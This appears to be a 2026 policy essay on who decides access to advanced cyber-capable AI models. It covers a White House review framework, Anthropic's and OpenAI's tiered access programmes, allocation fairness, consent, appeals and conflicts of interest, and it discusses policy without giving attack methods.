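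In the same week, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme that works with companies to find and fix software flaws. One of CNBC's sources expected the programme to give the White House the central role in deciding who may test or use new models, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, saying that testing was voluntary and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

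The denial may be literally true, since no public rule required a company to get approval. But it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, which three weeks earlier had described approval of individual customers. The evidence that the government controlled access is strong for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 in late June, but weaker for later models, where it comes mostly from unnamed sources.

The administration finished the framework for covered models in early August but did not publish it. According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion piece that relays Axios' sources, developers host models under review in secure environments, several officials have access, and the company's staff can make only limited use of the model for 30 days. The limit on staff needs better confirmation, because it would heavily burden companies that use their newest models to write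 code and the order doesn't mention it. Open models are reportedly exempt.

On 9 September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House's framework for testing AI models released. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed the next day that the framework was still unpublished. The government had shown it to some companies but had largely left out open-source developers. Companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, which gives them an advantage over new competitors that have to guess what the rules are.

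The list of trusted partners also caused confusion. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The government had not published any criteria for joining.

Conner's list of open questions in mid-October still included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. As of early December, there was no sign that the government had published the framework.

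The White House accord of 29 September doesn't set criteria for access. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page about internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, and as a step towards lighter regulation than the June order. A new group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, was created on 4 October and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027. The report could be a convenient occasion to publish criteria for access.

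The US government still has a role in at least one company's programme, reviewing applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access together with the company. This is narrower than approving every customer, since it covers only Anthropic's least restricted cybersecurity tier. Officials may well know things about applicants that Anthropic can't find out. But rejected applicants may be unable to tell whether the company or the government objected, and so whom to ask to reconsider.

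### Five questions about the framework

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it. The table compares her questions with the text of the order and with what the government had not published as of early December.

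| Question | What the order provides | What the public still couldn't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified cyber threshold, as judged by the NSA director | Which kinds of capability count |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | When the period starts and what happens when it ends |
| Who gets early access? | Partners that the developer and government select together | The criteria and the current list |
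| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No procedure, and no rights that a developer can enforce in court | Whether the framework contains an appeal |
| What will the public learn? | No duty to publish anything | Whether the government plans to report on its reviews |

De Mooy does not want the government to publish its test methods. She points out that export rules for encryption long used a public threshold, key length in bits, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A company could therefore tell whether the rules applied to it. For AI, the government could similarly name the kinds of automated attack that trigger a review without revealing how it tests for them.

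She also wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Officials who want a delay would therefore have to justify it. But a slow or understaffed agency could miss its deadline and allow a dangerous model to be released. A single short extension, with written reasons, would reduce that risk without making the review open-ended.

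### How other governments get access

Foreign governments have sought access to American models both to test them and to defend their own systems. For testing, the EU relies on the AI Act, which lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so it gives the Commission little power over a model that a developer offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1.

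Britain relies mainly on cooperation, through its AI Security Institute. Both the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. This didn't protect British customers when Washington cut off foreign users a few days later. The institute also temporarily lost early access to new models in September.

Access for defence has depended on the developers and, increasingly, on the US government. The EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined Project Glasswing in early June, after two months in which Anthropic chose the members. Such an invitation helps an agency find flaws but gives it no right to keep using the model.

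The June shutdown made some people in Europe fear that Washington could turn off the AI that European companies depend on. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that the shutdown should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The events support him, since the directive treated all foreign nationals alike and American customers lost the models too. But a European hospital has to plan for an interruption whatever Washington's motive. It would be sensible for the hospital to keep a second supplier, or an open model on its own machines, for any task that can't stop for 18 days.

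### Company, government or independent body?

| | The company decides | The government decides | An independent body decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model and sees how customers use it | Has intelligence about threats and knows which infrastructure is critical | Can hire specialists but needs others to share evidence |
| Accountability | To owners and customers | To courts, Congress and voters, if they can see the decisions | To whoever appoints it, under whatever rules it has |
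| Speed | Days to weeks for most applicants | About two weeks for the limited releases in June; slower for many applicants unless it hires staff | Slow to set up, then depends on staff |
| Likely abuse | Favouring large customers and refusing competitors | Rewarding allies and punishing critics | Going easy on the companies or officials who fund it |

The best argument for leaving the choice to companies is that it divides power. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI, but one whom the government rejects may have no alternative. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool, however good its designers' intentions. It prefers that developers voluntarily share models with CAISI, the government's testing centre, a few weeks before release. Officials could then warn those at risk without deciding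 who gets the model, and Congress would not have to pass a law.

This argument is weaker while only two companies run well-developed access programmes, since an applicant whom both reject has few alternatives. Companies also earn money from the customers they admit, and they don't suffer most of the harm if one of those customers attacks somebody else.

Governments can take account of those costs. They may also know that an applicant who seems respectable works for a foreign intelligence service, which no company could learn from a business registration. They can also direct help to a rural hospital that would never be a profitable customer. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes the administration's approach, accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the administration's action against Mythos may have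 been legitimate.

The centre mainly fears secret favouritism. It argues that without public rules, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that anything similar has happened.

The administration's treatment of Anthropic is more troubling, because the two were already in a legal fight. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive. But the White House asked OpenAI to limit a comparable model less than two weeks later, which suggests that security worries played a real part. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and published criteria would have made this easier to judge.

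The government also has an interest as a customer. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants a model for its own operations may not be the best judge of how long others should wait for it.

An independent body could apply the same standards under different presidents and to rival companies. In June, two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" (quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). He wanted the tests to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those risks. He also thought the government should be able to block a model if testing showed it was unacceptably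 dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the United States lacks both a trusted, standard way to evaluate frontier models and proportionate remedies for the problems it finds.

These proposals concern whether a model is safe to release, and a body that tests models well might have no particular skill at judging whether a bug hunter is honest. It would probably need a new law to make its decisions binding, and security clearances to see the most important evidence. It could also become too friendly with the few companies it oversees, especially if it hired from them or depended on their fees.

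### Dividing the decisions

The three arrangements look less like alternatives once we separate the decisions. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous for general release affects everyone, so elected governments have a strong claim to the final say. But they should base the decision on independent tests, put a time limit on it, and allow the developer to appeal. Which kinds of organisation should get early access is also a public question, because the answer determines whose hospitals and power stations are protected first. Governments can answer it by publishing criteria, without naming the members.

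Checking whether an applicant meets those criteria is mostly routine work. If 5,000 organisations applied and each took four hours to review, the work would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a year. The administration could manage this for 20 customers in June, but it would need a sizeable new office to do it for everyone, and would have to repeat some of the work whenever a customer's circumstances changed. Companies already have staff who do this and can monitor how customers behave afterwards.

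The government would still need a way to stop an applicant it knows to be dangerous. It could have a narrow veto, which an official would have to exercise in writing, citing a reason from a published list, such as control by a hostile state. An independent reviewer with security clearance could see the evidence even if the applicant could not. The Specialized Access tier would be a good place to try this because it is small and the government already takes part in its reviews.

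A wider range of options would also have helped in June. Under De Mooy's proposal, a review could end in release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay or a restriction under a named law. The government could have let vetted organisations keep using Mythos 5 while Anthropic worked on Fable's safeguards. It settled on roughly this arrangement two weeks later, after every customer had lost both models.

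Most of this would be more secure in law than in an executive order, which the next president can revoke. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and the possibility of a congressional override. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. A clear statutory power might make governments more willing to restrict models, since officials would no longer have to rely on broad readings of export law. That is a drawback for developers and users, but they would at least know the grounds for a restriction, how long it could last and where to challenge it.

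## What do fairness and consent require?

Even if people could learn from a clear law why they can't use a model, they might still have good reason to call the rule unfair. Attackers threaten small hospitals as well as large banks, yet a large bank is much more likely to get access. Many people also bear the risks of these models without having agreed to them.

### Who got in and who didn't

Most of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, because reporters have identified some of its members. The first group of about 50 organisations was mostly American, according to Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere asked for access, or at least for briefings on the flaws Anthropic had found.

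In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. None is in Africa or Latin America, and only India isn't a high-income country. The list is incomplete, and members' software also protects people in other countries, but access is still far from evenly spread.

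Most organisations in the newly admitted countries still had no access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that only a small, undisclosed number in India received it. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* cites a Bloomberg report that these included the technology companies Infosys and TCS, as well as CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. In Canada, the government got access through its national cybersecurity agency. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that Anthropic wouldn't name any other Canadian members.

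Access was also less secure for foreign organizations. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had only been invited, and learned after the June directive against foreign users that it could no longer get access. Early reports had counted it as a member. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the preview model.

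Glasswing also favoured large organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a rural water company would affect far fewer, however badly the company needs help. When the US government let Mythos 5 return in late June, the 100 or so approved organisations included many Fortune 500 companies, according to a source quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026).

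Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total were only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members would be one in a thousand of them.

Both companies now take applications from a much wider group. But as of early December 2026, neither appeared to have published a breakdown of approved users by size, sector or country. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the newer programmes have corrected the imbalance or repeated it on a larger scale.

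### Ten places and four applicants

Suppose a developer has 10 places left, each for one named user, and four organisations want 20 in total. These numbers are invented.

| | Places wanted | Damage from a successful attack | Fall in the chance of an attack if it gets every place | Security staff | Most it can pay per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 8 | $2 billion | 0.5 percentage points | 400 | $100,000 |
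| Rural water utility | 2 | $50 million | 4 points | None | $2,000 |
| Open-source project | 4 | $5 billion | 1 point | 5 volunteers | Nothing |
| Ministry in a low-income country | 6 | $400 million | 5 points | 2 | $10,000 |

The next table shows who gets the places if the developer ranks the applicants by one rule and fills each request in turn.

| Rule | Bank | Utility | Project | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
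| Greatest harm prevented per place | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Largest possible attack | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Greatest need | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Contribution to common infrastructure | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ability to pay | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal chance (average result) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The open-source project's four places would prevent an expected $50 million of damage (1% of $5 billion), or $12.5 million each. A place at the ministry would prevent about $3.3 million, one at the bank $1.25 million and one at the utility $1 million. This assumes that every place an organisation gets is equally useful.

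Anthropic's test for new Glasswing members was closer to the second rule, since it assessed how much damage an attack could do. Under that rule the bank moves ahead of the ministry, even though the bank already has 400 security staff and gains less from each place. Potential damage is easier to estimate than the difference access would make, but it's a poor substitute when some applicants are already well defended.

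Ranking applicants by need favours whoever is least able to cope without the model, so the utility comes first. Ranking them by contribution to common infrastructure puts the bank first, assuming it publishes its repairs to shared software while the utility and the ministry run software they can't change. OpenAI uses a version of this second rule when it considers whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

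Allocating access by ability to pay would put the project last, although its software would do the most damage if it failed. Ability to pay still affects access in the real programmes. Anthropic's programme isn't open to users on the free plan, and subscribers to the cheapest paid plan have to buy extra usage credits to run Mythos.

If the developer held a lottery for the 20 requested places, each applicant would get half of what it asked for on average. Applicants could improve their chances by asking for more than they need. The developer could prevent this by giving everyone two places and drawing lots for the last two.

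A security programme seems best run by choosing applicants mainly by how much harm their access would prevent, since its purpose is to prevent harm. But the developer depends on estimates from applicants, who have strong reason to exaggerate. Measuring harm in dollars also undervalues poor people's losses, since a failed health system may cost less money than a bank robbery and kill far more people. Reserving a few places for applicants in great need, and drawing lots between applicants who are about equal, would reduce the damage from such errors.

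The utility does badly under most of the rules. It might be better off if the company that makes its control software got a place, because one fix to that software could protect hundreds of utilities.

Reviewers' time, computing power and the developer's tolerance for misuse risk limit access to a hosted model. Anthropic's Defense Access has no default limit on users, so the fairness question there is whether the entry conditions exclude people who could use the model safely. Allocation rules matter more for the upper tiers, where reviews are slow and someone has to decide which applications to review first.

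### Did users really agree to the checks?

Anthropic uses the verification company Persona to collect and hold applicants' IDs and selfies. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promises to use the data only for verification and legal and safety duties, and not to train models on it. Anthropic staff can view records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. But ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic did not specify how long Persona keeps the documents.

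Anthropic's privacy policy describes handing over this data with the words "If you choose to do so", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. OpenAI, however, says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it can't make exceptions when it asks for ID.

Whether users have a real choice depends on what they lose by refusing. A hobbyist who refuses to show ID for Defense Access can keep using the ordinary model. A professional bug hunter who refuses may lose income to rivals who agreed, so for them the check is closer to a condition of work. Employees have even less choice, because an administrator accepts the terms for the whole organisation, and Red Team Access also requires background checks. Retained prompts raise the same problem, because they may contain information about patients or clients who have never heard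 of the programme.

A developer can justify a compulsory check if the check prevents serious misuse and collects no more data than it needs. The developer should defend it on those grounds rather than on consent, because consent adds little when people need access too much to refuse. A published deletion date would protect users more than another consent form.

### Did the system's owner agree to the test?

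Current rules protect this kind of consent best, at least on paper. Both companies require testers to have permission, and OpenAI also forbids exceeding it. In many countries, breaking into a computer without permission is a crime, even if a developer's contract allows it.

Developers normally rely on the tester's word that a system's owner has agreed to a test. They could ask for the signed agreement that defines the test's scope, then contact a random sample of owners to confirm it. Checking even one test in 50 would make lying riskier without delaying most honest work.

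Some systems also have several owners. A hospital can approve a test of its booking system, but its permission may not cover the cloud company whose servers run the system. Open-source maintainers can't refuse a scan, because their licences let anyone study the code. They can only ask people to report the findings more slowly, as some asked Anthropic to do. The organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into during tests had no chance to refuse.

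### Did the people in the training data agree?

Suppose a patient gives a blood sample for cancer research, and a developer later trains a biological model on a database that includes the patient's genome. The patient may have agreed to research in general without imagining a commercial model with dangerous uses. If they withdraw consent, the database can delete their record, but deleting it doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

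The published rules of Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes don't mention the people whose data trained the models. Anthropic promises not to train on applicants' passports, but its programme includes no similar promise for people whose personal data was already used to train its models. Unless the original consent form covered such training, those people haven't consented to it.

Asking everyone in a database of a million genomes for consent again would be impractical. The committees that already control access to genomic data could decide on people's behalf whether training a model fits what those people agreed to. Controls on sensitive biological data would help with future models, but they can't give people a say in models already trained on their data. Tiered access offers more limited protection to people in the training data, because a developer that hosts a model can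 block attempts to extract their personal details from it.

### Did the public agree to the risk?

People who never use AI can still lose their water supply in an AI-assisted attack or catch a disease that somebody designed with a model's help. Nobody asked them to accept these risks, and they can't opt out. But their individual consent can't be the standard. Releasing the model helps attackers and withholding it leaves some defenders exposed, so every option imposes some risk on them, and giving each person a veto would leave the developer with no permissible option.

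Public consent therefore has to come through institutions that people can influence. A legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and who answers for mistakes. Laws in California and the EU give the public some information about the risks, which is much less than a say in the decision. The American framework for reviewing models is voluntary, and voters couldn't judge it in early December because it was still unpublished. People outside the United States can't vote for the officials who apply it.

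Citizens of countries left out of the first access groups have a particularly strong claim to some of the protection, because they face attacks that use the same models and have no vote in the decision. A developer could partly meet that claim, without giving every country the model, by warning every country's emergency response team early about urgent flaws.

### Reasons, appeals and deadlines

Applicants can accept an unwelcome decision more easily if they know the rules, learn the reasons for the decision and can ask someone else to review it. Anthropic explains its rules fairly well, since it lists the evidence it wants for Red Team Access. OpenAI describes its criteria more broadly.

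OpenAI does much worse at giving reasons. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing Persona's identity check and then learning that they were unverified or ineligible. OpenAI wouldn't say which. The researcher had got into Anthropic's programme immediately, and a teammate got into OpenAI's after a few attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps caused by first applying through the wrong route.

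This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a good reason to refuse. But because OpenAI didn't give a reason, the applicant can't tell whether to correct a form, buy a different security key or give up. OpenAI also loses a way to find its own mistakes. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user who lost access through OpenAI's technical fault reports that support staff then called their new rejection a "definitive eligibility result".

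In August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification. By mid-November some applicants could try again, but support staff still couldn't overturn or explain a refusal. Anthropic has an appeal form for people who think it wrongly banned their account, and a help form for those whose ID check fails. The only option it mentions for applicants rejected from its cybersecurity programme is to reapply after seven days.

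Reapplying helps someone who has found better evidence, but not someone whose evidence was sufficient the first time, because the same reviewer or software may repeat the mistake. An appeal should go to a different person, who can overturn the decision and correct the rule that caused it.

Developers can reasonably worry that giving detailed reasons for a refusal would teach attackers how to pass screening. They could avoid most of this danger by naming only a category, such as identity, missing evidence, location or past conduct. If even the category would reveal an investigation, an independent reviewer could check the decision without disclosing the evidence to the applicant.

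Deadlines matter because a long silence has the same effect as a refusal. In October Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days, but by early December it had no target for Specialized Access. In August OpenAI gave no specific response time. When a company misses a deadline, the application could automatically go to a senior reviewer, but approving it automatically would be unsafe.

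Glasswing members moved into Anthropic's top tier without a new review of their access to current models. They had already met its security requirements, so this wasn't reckless. But Anthropic chose them before there was an open application process, and newcomers now face an in-depth review for the same tier. Reviewing everyone by the same rules after a year would remove the Glasswing members' advantage without interrupting anyone's work.

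### When a seller chooses among competitors

Cybersecurity companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios observed in June that access to models had become another source of advantage, and that selective access lets AI companies limit dangerous capabilities while still making money from them. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies, were in Glasswing from the start. Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026) notes that news of Mythos had already pushed down cybersecurity companies' shares in March.

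Companies with access have begun to use it as a selling point. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief that verified access through Anthropic's programme would give its customers a more accurate picture of their risks. If that's true, a competitor still waiting for approval has a worse product for reasons unrelated to its skill.

Anthropic is also a competitor, because it sells a scanner called Claude Security. A company that wants to build a rival scanner on Mythos has to tell Anthropic what the product does, who will use it and how customers will interact with it. By early December, there was no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI had rejected a company to protect its own products. But an applicant rejected without reasons would find it hard to tell whether that had happened.

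In a paper for Aspen Digital, Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the telecommunications company Comcast argue that letting developers choose privately and case by case who gets access distorts markets and leaves gaps in security. Developers don't know all the equipment that phone networks, power grids and factories use, so they may overlook a whole industry. Garg and colleagues compare the situation to the early years of vulnerability reporting, before researchers and companies agreed on rules for disclosing flaws.

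They want public rules on five questions: who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order people get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets and enforces the terms. Their case for published rules is convincing. But they would give priority to organisations whose disruption would have national consequences, which would probably help Comcast, and none of the five questions covers how a rejected applicant can appeal.

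Developers could reduce the conflict of interest without waiting for a common framework. They could keep rivals' applications away from their own product teams, apply the same deadlines to partners and competitors, and let an outside auditor compare the decisions. The auditor should look especially at companies that were refused access shortly before the developer launched a similar product.

### How far do the developers' replies go?

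Developers can fairly reply that access is much wider than it was in April. They have opened programmes to individuals, put models into products that smaller organisations can buy, and helped pay for open-source security.

Anthropic's funding helps less than the headline figures suggest. Through Glasswing, it gave $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. Its newer Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million, all in Claude credits, so about 90% of the combined total is credits. Credits help a project that can't afford the model, but not a maintainer who has no time to check its findings. Anthropic also planned to start with a few large grants, which is a sensible way to learn what works but favours foundations with staff who can write applications.

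Opening Defense Access and Daybreak Blue to individuals is a good solution for people who analyse malware or check reported flaws, but not for independent researchers who write exploits, because both companies generally limit access for exploit writing to organisations. A well-run bug bounty platform could sponsor these researchers, check their records and take responsibility for supervising them.

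The rural water utility has nobody to run Mythos, so products built on the model could help it more than direct access would. But the utility still has to afford the product, and its supplier needs Anthropic's approval. Access through products therefore reaches more people, while Anthropic still decides who can supply them.

The ministry gets the least from these replies. Anthropic said in June that it intended to extend Glasswing to many more countries. By October, however, it could refuse an organisation whose legal environment meant it might be forced to hand over access. That may be a reasonable worry, but the ministry's security staff can't change their country's laws. A trusted regional response team could instead run the model for several governments, with permission from each, and send them only the findings and fixes. Anthropic already accepts applications for managed services that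 work this way, so it could invite such teams to apply and give them credits to cover the cost.
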